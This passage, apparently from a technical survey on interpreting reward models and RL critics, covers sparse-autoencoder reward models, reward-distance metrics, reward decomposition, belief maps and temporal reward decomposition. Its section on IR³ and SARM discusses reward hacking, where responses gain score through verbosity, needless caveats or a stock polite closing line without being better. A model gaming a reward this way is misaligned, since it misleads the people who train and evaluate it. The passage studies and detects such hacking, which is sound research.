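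Their alternative, SARM, uses a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that rewrites the activations of another network as a combination of a few features drawn from a very large set, in the hope that a person can put a name to each feature. They trained one on activations from the middle layer of Llama 3, an open language model, using about a billion tokens of ordinary text. They took activations only from the last token of each sentence, to favour features of whole sentences over features of single words. They then discarded the upper half of the model and attached a linear output, so that

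reward = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + …

where zᵢ is how active feature i is and wᵢ is a fixed weight. Finally they trained the weights and the lower layers on ordinary preference data, with the autoencoder frozen.

GPT-4o described each feature based on the passages that activated it. A feature for harmful advice had a weight of −0.00088, and one for calculation and programming had a weight of +0.00080. Such labels need checking. For example, the passages for a positively weighted feature labelled "ethical considerations" include a warning about sharing sensitive information, but also a stock closing line inviting further questions. A model could earn that part of the reward by adding a polite closing line.

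Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, it is easy to edit. Zhang, Shi and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant, which raised the scores of good responses to safety prompts and hardly changed other scores. The formula guarantees that responses without the feature keep their score, so the experiment's useful finding is that the feature was mostly inactive in other responses.

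The largest SARM was readable without losing accuracy on RewardBench 2, which tests whether reward models prefer the better response. It scored 73.6, compared with 71.8 for a strong conventional model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama and 66.5 for ArmoRM, a multi-attribute model. Replacing its trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size reduced the score to 68.4. These results come from one benchmark, and the two smaller SARMs scored only 62.5 and 64.2.

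An analyst who cannot rebuild the reward model can look for features in an existing one. *SAFER* (2025) picks out the features whose activity differs most between the responses people chose and those they rejected, then has GPT-4o rate how relevant each feature is to safety.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, go further and do without the reward model. They start from a known property of training with a drift penalty. If the policy has reached the optimum, then for every response to a given prompt

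score = penalty weight × log-ratio + a constant for that prompt

In the earlier example, the constant is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. A response with a score of 0.9 would have a log-ratio of 8, and its total would again be 0.5. At the optimum, every response to a prompt has the same total, so only the split between score and penalty shows which responses the training favoured.

The formula means that comparing a model before and after training shows roughly what the training rewarded. Beigi and colleagues trained a network to identify the trained model's response when it was mixed with four from the original model, and used the network's output as a reconstructed reward. Across five known reward models, the rank correlation between the reconstructed and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89. They then split the reconstruction into features with a sparse autoencoder and flagged features with unusually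 large contributions on examples of reward hacking, meaning responses that earn a high score without being good.

In a model with length bias, the 22 flagged features fell into four groups: verbose elaboration, restatement, needless caveats and padded lists. Their combined contribution identified hacked responses with an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.79 for a simple length-based rule. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen hacked response ranks above a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5.) In a synthetic test, training against the flagged features reduced the gap between the proxy reward and the true one from 1.86 to 0.41.

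The method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hacking in question, so it will not find a kind that nobody has thought of. It also reconstructs the reward from behaviour. If the policy has generalized wrongly, the reconstruction may reward things the real reward never did, which makes it a poor substitute for the log in determining whether the reward or the policy went wrong.

Another reason to be careful with features that appear to track quality is that simpler properties of the text may explain them. Nagilla, Manta and Jameson (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, split reasoning samples from GRPO training into high-reward and low-reward groups and trained a sparse autoencoder on their activations. A small subset of its 16,384 features separated the groups well. However, a classifier based only on word counts also reached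 an AUC of 0.75 to 0.83, and three facts about layout (length, whether the reasoning section was closed, and whether the answer was in a box) reached 0.70. A boxed answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward samples and 69% of the low-reward ones. The features mostly recorded whether the model had finished, so a word-count test is a useful first check on any apparent "good reasoning" feature.

### Different numbers, same behaviour

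The ambiguity that Michaud and colleagues noticed complicates reading a reward function or comparing two of them. Like shaping, multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant leaves the optimal policies unchanged. So does moving reward between possible outcomes when the next state is random, provided the average stays the same. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that, in a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies identically if and only if they differ only in these three ways.

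For language models, the choice of constant matters. Doubling the score without doubling the drift penalty changes the training objective, because the penalty then has less weight relative to the score.

A canonical form removes the shaping before the comparison. Gleave and colleagues define theirs as

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions. If shaping raises the reward for entering s′, it lowers the average reward for leaving s′ to match, and the first term in the brackets cancels the change. The second term does the same for s, and the third removes a constant.

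The table shows this for two states, L and G, with one action and γ = 0.5. The average weights both states equally. The original reward is 1 for moving from L to G. The shaped version adds a potential of 2 at G.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| L to L | 0 | 0 | −0.375 |
| L to G | 1 | 2 | 0.375 |
| G to L | 0 | −2 | 0.125 |
| G to G | 0 | −1 | −0.125 |

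The shaped reward seems to penalize leaving G heavily, but it has the same canonical form as the original. The EPIC distance of Gleave and colleagues is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between two canonical forms over a chosen set of transitions. Correlation does not depend on scale, so the distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites.

In a maze task, researchers measured the distance between learned reward functions and the true one, then trained a policy on each. A reward model trained on preference comparisons was 0.057 from the true reward, and its policy had a return of −5.57, close to the −5.19 achieved by training on the true reward. Two reward models trained by imitating an expert were 0.40 and 0.89 from the true reward, and their policies had returns of −27.3 and −30.7, respectively.

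The measured distance between two rewards depends heavily on the choice of transitions. Gleave and colleagues built a misleading reward, identical to the true one except that it is larger near a spot agents rarely visit. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on an expert's path and 0.40 on a mixture of expert and random movement. A policy trained on the misleading reward scored −30.4. Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small distance limits how much return an optimal policy can lose, but the limit includes a factor of 16/(1 − γ), which is 1,600 at γ = 0.99, so it will often be too loose to use.

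Later work found other weaknesses in the canonical form. It averages over transitions that may be impossible, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that a learned reward model gives inaccurate values for these, since they are outside its training data. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) point out that an agent moving one square at a time in a 10 × 10 grid can make fewer than 400 of at least 10,000 conceivable transitions. They propose a version of the canonical form that tolerates missing transitions.

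Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC does not bound the worst-case loss once non-optimal policies are included, and they offer a family of distances that does. One of their canonical forms is the average of R + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is the true value for some fixed policy. This average is the policy's advantage, which shaping does not change.

Canonical forms make rewards easier to compare but can be hard to interpret. The one in the table, for example, gives a reward of 0.125 for leaving the goal. To make a reward easier to read, Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, search among all its shaped versions for the simplest, such as the one with the smallest average absolute value. In the table, the absolute values sum to 1 for the original and 5 for the shaped version, so the search would discard the shaped version. In a 10 × 10 grid, the method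 recovered something close to a single reward at the goal, even after the researchers had disguised it with random shaping. Reward functions learned from preferences or demonstrations stayed noisy. Since shaping could not remove the noise, Jenner and Gleave take it as a sign of real errors in what those models had learned.

Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies, but trained agents are seldom optimal. Jenner and Gleave warn that shaping can make a task easier or harder to learn, so two equivalent rewards may still produce different agents. A bad reward can also coexist with a good agent. In the maze, the two imitation-based rewards were learned alongside policies that scored −5.43 and −5.05, about as well as the policy trained on the true reward. The rewards were adequate on the paths those policies took and failed only when used to train a new policy from scratch. CoinRun showed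 that a reward at a distance of 0 from the intended one doesn't guarantee a good agent either.

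## Splitting a value estimate by source of reward

A log of component rewards shows what the agent has received so far, but not which rewards the critic predicts from a given state. A value estimate of 4 could reflect an almost certain reward of 4, or a likely gain of 6 combined with a likely loss of 2. A critic with a separate output for each component reward can show which case applies.

### Why the parts add up

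We now add a penalty of 5 for falling in to the earlier example of the game character at the edge of the pit. A jump still succeeds four times in five, and the policy still jumps three times in four.

| | Coin | Fall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q(jump) | 8 | −1 | 7 |
| Q(walk) | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| V at the edge | 6 | −2 | 4 |

Each row adds up, and this holds in general. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of components, R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … The return is a discounted sum of rewards, so it is the same weighted sum of component returns. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, which gives

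Q(s,a) = w₁Q₁(s,a) + w₂Q₂(s,a) + …

*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) proves this in a few lines. The averages add up even when the components depend on each other, as when a jump that wins the coin never ends in a fall. The proof does require a single fixed policy. Each Qᵢ is the average return in component i when the agent follows its actual policy, not the policy that would suit component i best.

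State values, advantages and prediction errors split the same way, because they come from adding and subtracting rewards and values. An experimenter can therefore run the withheld-reward test on one component at a time.

Shaping rewards are worth estimating with a separate output. Shaping of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) lowers every action value in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the shaping output should be the same for every action in that state. If it differs between actions, either the critic is wrong or the shaping has some other form.

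### Which next action to bootstrap from

MacGlashan and colleagues give a three-step recipe for converting an ordinary critic. Give the network one output per component, train each output with the usual update but its own component reward, and add up the weighted outputs before using them to improve the policy. The training target for component i is then

rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a′)

Q-learning, which has no separate actor, takes the action with the highest Q in each state and uses that action as a′ in its targets. When Q is split into components, the target for each Qᵢ should use the action with the highest total Q, because that is the action the agent takes. An easy mistake is to let each component use the action with the highest Qᵢ, which may be a different action for each component.

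Suppose a path forks, with an apple worth 10 on the left and a pear worth 10 on the right, and the agent can reach only one of them. One step before the fork, it can instead take a reward of 15 and end the episode. If each component bootstraps from its own best action, the apple and pear outputs for heading to the fork are 10 each. They total 20, so the agent passes up the 15 and collects only 10 at the fork. If both components bootstrap from the action the whole agent would take at the fork, say left, the outputs are 10 and 0, so the agent correctly takes the 15.

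*Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) describes an architecture, HRA, in which each component uses its own best action. The goal was faster learning, since a component often depends on only a few features of the state, which makes its value easier to learn. The HRA agent beat human performance at the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. An agent can therefore play well even if its component outputs don't forecast the reward it will receive.

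*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) compared HRA with two alternatives that differ from it only in the choice of a′.

| Method | Next action a′ in the target | What output i estimates |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | The best action for component i alone | What an agent pursuing only component i would earn |
| drSARSA | The action the agent takes next, including random exploration | What the agent earns while exploring |
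| drQ | The action with the highest total | What the agent earns by always taking its best action |

Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that drQ's outputs converge to the correct component values of the optimal policy, if the values are stored in a table and the usual conditions for Q-learning hold. The usual proof does not apply directly to the components, because the action with the highest total can keep changing early in training. They showed that these changes no longer prevent convergence after a finite number of updates.

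They then trained neural network versions of all three methods in a small grid containing cliffs, a monster, gold and two treasures. In the cell directly below a treasure, the HRA agent repeatedly moved right into a wall until the episode ran out. Its component values showed why. Taking the treasure ended the episode, but for each of the other three actions the gold output predicted an extra gold reward, as if the agent would fetch the gold next, while the treasure output was calculated as if the agent would take the treasure next. The other two agents learned the best route, and their outputs came close to the exact component values. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, those two methods learned to land safely, while HRA's policy kept getting worse.

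HRA's outputs explain the agent's choices because the agent acts on their sum. But they don't reliably predict which rewards it will collect, so a high gold value doesn't necessarily mean that the agent is about to collect gold. Some later methods avoid this problem. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) contrasts HRA with RD², which bootstraps every component from the action with the highest total value.

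This mistake is easier to avoid in actor-critic methods because the actor supplies one next action that all components share. A PPO critic estimates V(s′), which already averages over the policy's actions, so there is no next action a′ to choose.

### Comparing two actions

Juozapaitis and colleagues explain why an agent prefers one action to another by subtracting the second action's component values from those of the first. They call the result a reward difference explanation. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the Atari game Gopher, in which a farmer protects carrots. The agent earns 0.8 for hitting the gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole. In one state, it chose "move left" over "move left and strike".

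| Action | Gopher | Ground | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEFT | 0.882 | 0.683 | 1.565 |
| LEFTFIRE | 0.486 | 0.730 | 1.216 |
| Difference | +0.396 | −0.047 | +0.349 |

The gopher component decides the choice, since LEFTFIRE would win by 0.047 on the ground component alone. Filling holes accounts for 44% of the value of LEFT, but the agent expects nearly the same amount from it under either action. The size of a component's value is therefore a poor guide to its role in a decision, just as a component's average reward was a poor guide to its effect on a GRPO update.

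Lu and colleagues bootstrapped both outputs from the whole agent's action, so these numbers avoid HRA's problem, but they depend on how accurately a network split the reward. In this version of the method, the agent received only the total reward, and the network learned to divide it in two. The researchers then checked by hand which part was the gopher reward. In the next state, where the agent earned both rewards at once, the network predicted 0.827 and 0.199 instead of 0.8 and 0.15. The second prediction is off by 0.049, about as much as the difference in the ground component, so the sign of that difference is doubtful. The gopher difference is eight times as large, so the conclusion about the gopher is much safer.

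With many components, a full list of differences is hard to take in. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it to a minimal sufficient explanation. Suppose the differences between two actions are +4, +3, +1, −5 and −0.5. The disadvantages add up to 5.5, and the smallest set of advantages that outweighs them is +4 and +3. The next step is to find the fewest disadvantages that make both of these advantages necessary. The −5 is enough, because it outweighs the +4 that would remain without the +3. The explanation therefore consists of +4, +3 and −5.

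### Diagnosing faults in training

MacGlashan and colleagues used component values to find out why training goes wrong. They modified soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous actions such as the force applied by a robot's motors. SAC learns action values from stored past steps and gives the policy a bonus for keeping its actions varied. The modified version, SAC-D, has one output per component reward and treats the bonus as another component.

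The basic recipe needed two changes to stop performing worse than SAC. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because a policy tends to choose actions that a critic overrates. Taking the lower estimate separately for each component makes the total too low. If one critic predicts 5 and 3 for two components and the other predicts 3 and 5, both totals are 8, but the separate minimums add up to only 6. SAC-D instead takes every component from the critic with the lower total. The second change was to use CAGrad, a training method that stops one component's large errors from dominating the shared layers.

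On eight simulated control tasks, SAC-D with both changes did slightly better than SAC overall, though its scores varied more. Without CAGrad, it did about as well as SAC on most tasks but much worse on Ant, a four-legged robot. Ant episodes rarely end early, and the critic made very large errors when they did. In an ordinary critic, such errors may partly cancel, because an early end cuts off both the reward for moving forward and the penalty for using the motors. When the researchers removed early endings from the task, both algorithms improved and the gap narrowed. CAGrad slows training. On one task, SAC-D trained at 26 steps per second with CAGrad and 142 without it, compared with 174 for SAC.

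To measure how much each component affects the agent's decisions, MacGlashan and colleagues introduced a metric called influence. It compares one step of policy improvement with and without component i:

Iᵢ = λ‖∇Q − ∇Q₋ᵢ‖ = λ‖wᵢ∇Qᵢ‖

Here λ is a step size, Q₋ᵢ is the total without component i, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the action, evaluated at the policy's preferred action. The second form follows because subtracting Q₋ᵢ from the total leaves wᵢQᵢ. A component whose value is large but nearly the same for every action has little influence. The researchers usually divide each influence by the sum of all the components' influences.

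Influence measures how strongly a component pulls on the action, but it doesn't show which component determines the action chosen. If the preferred action is at a smooth peak of the total value, the pulls cancel out. With only two components, the pulls are then equal and opposite, so each component gets half the influence.

In Bipedal Walker Hardcore, a two-legged robot crosses rough ground and receives a reward for moving forward and a penalty for falling. During one run, forward progress had more influence than the fall penalty except at two points: when the robot was about to fall into a pit, and when it stood still, stuck at an obstacle.

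In Lunar Lander, averaged over 10 training runs, the crash penalty had a lot of influence early in training and less later. Shaping rewards for position, angle and speed kept a large share of the influence throughout, which the researchers saw as a sign that the agent might rely on them too heavily. Shaping of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) would have no influence if the critic were correct, so this finding is also a reason to check the shaping formula and the critic.

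Component values also helped them diagnose three faults.

**Missing information in the state.** In Lunar Lander, the researchers compared each of the critic's outputs with the return the agent later collected from that reward component. Most matched well, but the landing output leveled off near the end of successful episodes while the true value kept rising. The simulator waits many steps after touchdown before giving the landing reward, and the agent's observations do not change during the wait, so the critic had no input showing how close the reward was. At γ = 0.99, a landing reward of 100 has a discounted value of about 79 when it is 24 steps away and 99 when it is one step away.

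The researchers added an input that counts the steps since the lander stopped moving. They fitted two new landing critics, one with this input and one without, to 2,000 episodes from a single policy. Over the last 25 steps of 200 successful landings, the new input reduced the root-mean-square error from 5.61 to 1.05 and raised the correlation with the actual return from 0.52 to 0.996.

**Impossible values.** A crash can only cost the lander points, so the crash value should never be above zero. Once the agent had learned to land, though, the crash output drifted above and below zero. An ordinary critic would hide this error in its total. The researchers capped the training target at zero and penalized positive outputs, which kept the estimates negative but did not change how well the agent learned. They demonstrated the fault with a store of 20,000 past steps instead of the usual million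 because the fault was most pronounced at that size.

One component of the reward can inhibit learning. A walker that moves at random falls far more often than it makes progress. Early in training on Bipedal Walker Hardcore, the fall penalty had the most influence and the value output for forward progress stayed near zero, so the agent was learning to stand still. The researchers cut the weight of the penalty to 0.01 and raised it gradually to 1. Over 10 runs, this significantly increased forward progress in the first 200,000 training steps.

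SAC-D eventually learned good policies in both environments without these repairs. The experiments show that component values can locate a fault, but they don't test how often the method would prevent a training run from failing.

### What people learn from component values

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested whether component values help people who are not AI experts. They recruited 124 participants at Oregon State University, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. Participants watched an agent make 14 decisions in a simple strategy game, predicting each one before seeing it. Afterwards, some saw bars showing the component values of each action, some saw saliency maps, some both and some neither. At the end, everyone described how the agent made its decisions.

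People who saw both the bars and the maps gave significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, the bars made a significant difference (p = 0.012) and the maps a marginal one (p = 0.086). Neither explanation made people consistently better at predicting what the agent would do. At three of the 14 decisions, people with both explanations made the worst predictions and people with neither made the best. The group with both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

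The bars also exposed a flaw in the agent's value estimates, which the researchers called "paranoia". The bars often showed large expected losses from damage to friendly units, even for attacks on enemies, although the trained agent appeared to attack friends only when it had no other option. Only eight participants noticed the flaw, and all eight had seen the bars.

The cause was the training method, drSARSA. During training the agent took random actions at a rate that fell to 10%, and some of these hit friendly units. The bars showed the return of this exploring agent, but participants watched an agent that had stopped exploring. Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that exploring less would not solve this, because the critic can't learn the values of inferior actions unless the agent tries them.

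Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked a narrower question: whether people could work out which rewards an agent prioritizes. After screening, they had 127 Amazon Mechanical Turk participants for a driving game and 159 for Ms. Pac-Man. Half the conditions included component bars. They also varied which moments of play people saw, choosing them either at random or with HIGHLIGHTS, a method that picks states where the choice of action matters most.

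The bars improved people's answers in both games. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Ms. Pac-Man, and adding it to the bars did not significantly improve answers overall. The combination may have helped when an agent's priorities were close together. For a driving agent that earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, 55% of answers were right with both, 44% with the bars alone and 26% with HIGHLIGHTS alone, but the confidence intervals were wide. People who saw the bars did not report more confidence or satisfaction than people who saw HIGHLIGHTS videos, even though their answers were better.

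Two features of the design weaken the result as evidence about what an agent will do. Septon and colleagues trained their agents with HRA, which updates each component separately, so the bars could include rewards that the agent would never collect. In Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers also determined each agent's priorities partly from its Q-values, so the bars showed some of the information that determined the right answers.

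The reward weights would have been a misleading guide to the agent's priorities. The maze contains so many ordinary pills that an agent with equal weights concentrated on them, even though each pill was worth 1 point and a ghost was worth at least 20.

### Where the components come from

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists six works that combine the method with other kinds of explanation, and *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) reviews drQ among explanation methods for wireless communication. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) further splits each component by when the reward arrives.

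All of these methods need a reward that someone has already divided into parts. *TalkToAgent* (2025) automates this step by having a language model rewrite the reward function's code so that it returns named components. An analyst can check that the components add up to the original reward on every logged step. This catches arithmetic mistakes, but not misleading names or an unhelpful division.

Some rewards cannot be split into a sum of components. Suppose a response earns a reward of 1 if it is both correct and brief, and 0 otherwise. If half of all responses are correct and half are brief, the average reward could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, depending on how many responses are both, so it cannot be calculated from separate values for correctness and brevity. The designer can treat "correct and brief" as a single component, but then the critic no longer estimates the two qualities separately.

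Rewards that depend on each other are a lesser problem. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent can eat ghosts only after eating an energy pill. Lu and colleagues found that their network struggled to separate these two rewards, and they describe the dependence as a violation of additivity. But the two rewards still add up to the total at every step, and a critic that receives them separately can learn both values. The dependence does affect how to interpret those values, because the pill makes the later ghost rewards possible and so much of its benefit will appear in the ghost component.

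The method also cannot separate two things tied to the same reward component. CoinRun's reward has only one component, 10 points for reaching the coin, so splitting its critic would return the original value estimate and would not show whether the critic responds to the coin or to the wall beside it. Similarly, if a reward model has a hidden length bias, the critic's output for that model's score would include the bias without isolating it, as the reward log does.

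MacGlashan and colleagues add that the method is most useful when the policy learns directly from Q-values. If the policy learns mainly from actual returns, as in PPO with λ close to 1, the link between the component estimates and the agent's choices is weaker.

Component values also cannot show what the agent would do under different weights. *Strategy Masking* (2025) multiplies each component by an adjustable weight, either during training or afterwards, to steer an agent away from unwanted behaviour. During training, its version of Q-learning bootstraps from the action with the highest weighted total, which avoids the problem with HRA.

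Changing the weights afterwards is less reliable, because the component values still describe the old policy. For example, the agent that always turns left at the fork for the apple values heading to the fork at 10 for the apple and 0 for the pear. If a user sets the weight on apples to zero, the estimated value of heading to the fork drops to 0, although an agent retrained to collect pears would earn 10 there.

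### Component critics fitted after training

Most existing agents have a critic with one output. An analyst can still freeze such an agent's policy, run it many times, log the component rewards, and train a new critic to predict the return from each component. MacGlashan and colleagues tested the extra landing input this way. If the new critic fits well, its outputs show what the policy earns from each source, and their sum is close to the true value.

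The fitted critics do not show what the original critic had learned. Suppose the original critic gives the edge of the pit a value of 6, while the fitted critics correctly give 6 for the coin and −2 for the fall, so the original estimate is 2 too high. The original critic may have ignored the fall penalty, or it may have predicted the penalty correctly and overestimated the coin at 8. Its single output is 6 in either case. Forcing the fitted outputs to add up to 6 would not show which error it made, because infinitely many pairs of numbers have that sum.

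When component critics train alongside the policy, their weighted sum is the value estimate the policy learned from. Errors in their outputs, such as a positive value for crashing, are therefore errors the policy was exposed to during training. The analyst has to decide before training starts whether to use component critics, because retraining an old agent with them produces a different agent. On Bipedal Walker Hardcore, SAC-D with CAGrad did significantly better than SAC on the same total reward, so a split made by retraining may describe an agent that behaves differently from the original.

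## Splitting a value estimate by when and where reward is expected

A critic with a separate output for each reward component can show that the agent expects a coin, but not which coin or how soon. Relatively few researchers have tried to recover this information. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* counts 31 works that explain an action by its expected outcome, which makes this the least common approach. Of these, 16 predict future states and 10 predict future rewards.

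### Two futures with the same value

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, argue that nobody can work out from a value which future the agent expects. Their example is a task with two steps and no discounting. The agent first moves up or down, for no reward. In both the upper and lower states, one action then earns 2 and the other earns 1.

An agent has a value of 2 at the start whether it goes up or down before taking the 2. Once Q-learning has converged, agents that take either path have identical action values everywhere and differ only in how they break the tie on the first move. An observer therefore can't tell from the values which path an agent will follow. Yau and colleagues state this as a theorem about any task with more than one optimal policy. The theorem also rules out predicting an agent's path from the behaviour of earlier agents with similar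 values.

They prove that the expected future can't be recovered from values alone, but they conclude more broadly that no method applied after training could recover it. Someone who also knows the environment and the tie-breaking rule can easily trace the path. The agent goes up, reaches a state with action values of 2 and 1, and takes the action valued at 2.

An agent's internal activations can also hold more information than its value estimates. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They trained probes with only 160 parameters on the agent's activations at each square. The probes predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction, far better than similar probes trained only on the board. Editing the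 activations steered the agent towards different plans.

These probes, like tracing the policy through the environment, show what the agent will do. The critic's estimate may be based on a different future, because the critic learned it from what happened during training. Recovering that future requires some record of the training.

### Belief maps

The remedy that Yau and colleagues propose is to keep this record while the agent learns. For each state *s* and action *a*, a belief map H(s,a) holds the expected number of future visits to every state-action pair, with later visits discounted by γ. Q-learning and the belief map use matching updates:

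Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γQ(s′,a\*) − Q(s,a)]

H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α[1(s,a) + γH(s′,a\*) − H(s,a)]

Here a\* is the action with the highest Q in the next state, and 1(s,a) is a map with a 1 at the pair the agent just visited and 0 everywhere else. The second update uses this map where the first uses the reward.

If both tables start at zero, multiplying each entry of H(s,a) by the reward for that pair and adding up the results always gives Q(s,a). The proof is by induction. Both sides start at 0. If they are equal before an update, multiplying the update for H by the rewards and adding up the results turns 1(s,a) into r and H(s′,a\*) into Q(s′,a\*). This gives the update for Q, so the two sides are still equal afterwards. Yau and colleagues prove the same result for Monte Carlo learning and for double Q-learning, which keeps two Q-tables and needs two maps.

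For example, in the earlier two-state chain, leaving B earns 1 and leaving A earns nothing. With a learning rate of 0.5, the map for state A develops as follows.

| Episode | Expected visits to A | Expected visits to B | V(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only B has a reward, so V(A) equals the expected number of visits to B. After three episodes, the map also predicts 0.875 visits to A, but the correct count is 1 because the agent is already there. A low count may therefore mean that learning is unfinished, rather than that the agent has learned it will probably not arrive.

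The guarantee requires that the reward depend only on the state and action, and that both tables start at zero. If Q(B) started at 1 and the map at 0, the first visit would leave Q(B) at 1 while the map accounted for only 0.5 of it. Each further visit would halve the gap. Yau and colleagues note that a map with random starting values still converges to the true visit counts, but much of the mismatch could remain in states the agent rarely visits.

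An analyst could also build the map after training if the agent uses a table. Replaying a complete, ordered log of updates from the same starting values would reproduce both tables, and the log needs to include only the step the agent took, the learning rate and a\* for each update. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the log contains information that the values don't.

The guarantee does not hold with deep networks. Yau and colleagues train a second network to minimize the squared difference between H(s,a) and 1(s,a) + γH(s′,a\*). They explain that the first step of the induction fails because both networks start with random weights, and the later steps fail because updates spread to other states differently in the two networks.

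One can still multiply a learned map by the rewards and compare the result with Q. A large gap means the map does not accurately account for the value estimate. A small gap is weaker evidence that it does, since errors can cancel and visits to states without rewards do not affect the sum.

### An older idea with a different purpose

Belief maps closely resemble the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. *A neurally plausible model learns successor representations in partially observable environments* (2019) defines it as the expected discounted number of visits to each state, given the present state and the policy:

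M(s,s′) = average of [1(s₀ = s′) + γ1(s₁ = s′) + γ²1(s₂ = s′) + …], starting from s₀ = s

Each 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. As before, multiplying the visits by the rewards gives the value. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) reviews the wide use of M in engineering and in models of the brain. One advantage is that an agent can keep M when the rewards change and immediately recalculate the values of its current policy.

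Yau and colleagues wanted a map that matches the agent's Q-values throughout learning, which makes the choice of update rule important. *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* explains that M can be learned by bootstrapping or by crediting each new state directly to the states visited before it. Under suitable conditions both methods reach the same M, but their estimates differ considerably during learning. An analyst who learns M with a different rule from the critic's can therefore describe the states the policy will lead to accurately and still not match a half-trained critic.

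### What belief maps found in three small tasks

The most useful demonstration for diagnosis is a simplified game of blackjack. Yau and colleagues compared a well-trained agent with one that learned from a small, fixed replay buffer (a store of past steps). In their example, the player has 7 and the dealer shows 5. The second agent's belief map put too much weight on going bust after a hit, which explains why the agent stuck too early. No single card can take 7 past 21, so the expected bust must come from a later hit.

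For example, suppose a buffer contains ten hits on a total of 15, and eight of them went bust. In the real game, seven of the thirteen card ranks would bust the hand, or 54%. The agent can't tell that its sample was unlucky, so it learns a bust rate of 80%. Simulating the agent with fresh cards would show it sticking early, but those cards would be drawn at the true rate, so the simulation alone wouldn't reveal why.

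In a taxi game, the maps for the best and second-best actions sometimes showed two different routes of equal value, an example of the ambiguity the theorem describes. In another state, the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck where it was. Maps from deep networks were fuzzier but showed similar patterns.

In the third task, cart-pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The expected states did not match a simulated run, which Yau and colleagues attribute to the agent's coarse state representation, which sorted positions, angles and speeds into 162 bins. A simulation from one exact starting point follows the same path every time. The belief map averages over the different paths that result from small differences within a bin, so the mismatch was not necessarily a mistake by the agent.

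The size of the table limits the method. With 162 states and two actions, a full table has 324 × 324 entries, or about 105,000. Yau and colleagues suggest mapping human concepts instead of states, so that a chess program could explain a move by predicting that a knight will be pinned. Such a map could account for Q exactly only if the reward depended on nothing but the chosen concepts.

### Predicting the reward at each step

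Splitting a value by time needs far fewer outputs. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, illustrate their method with a drone choosing between two paths. The upper path leads to a treasure worth 4 and the lower path to four coins worth 1 each. At γ = 0.95 the action values are 3.26 and 3.52, which look similar. Splitting them by step reveals the difference:

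| Action | Now | 1 step later | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

The rewards add up to 4 on both paths, and the drone prefers the coins only because they arrive sooner. Their method, temporal reward decomposition (TRD), gives the critic one output for each of the next N rewards and one for all rewards after that. The outputs add up to the ordinary value for the same reason that component values do.

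The first output's training target is the reward the agent received. Every other output's target comes from the next state's outputs, multiplied by γ and shifted one place, because a reward two steps away now will be one step away after the next step. Here are the targets for moving down when N = 3.

| Output | Next state's output | Target for moving down |
|---|---|---|
| Reward now | 1 | Actual reward = 0 |
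| 1 step later | 0.95 | 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 |
| 2 steps later | 0.90 | 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90 |
| Everything after that | 0.86 | 0.95 × (0.90 + 0.86) = 1.67 |

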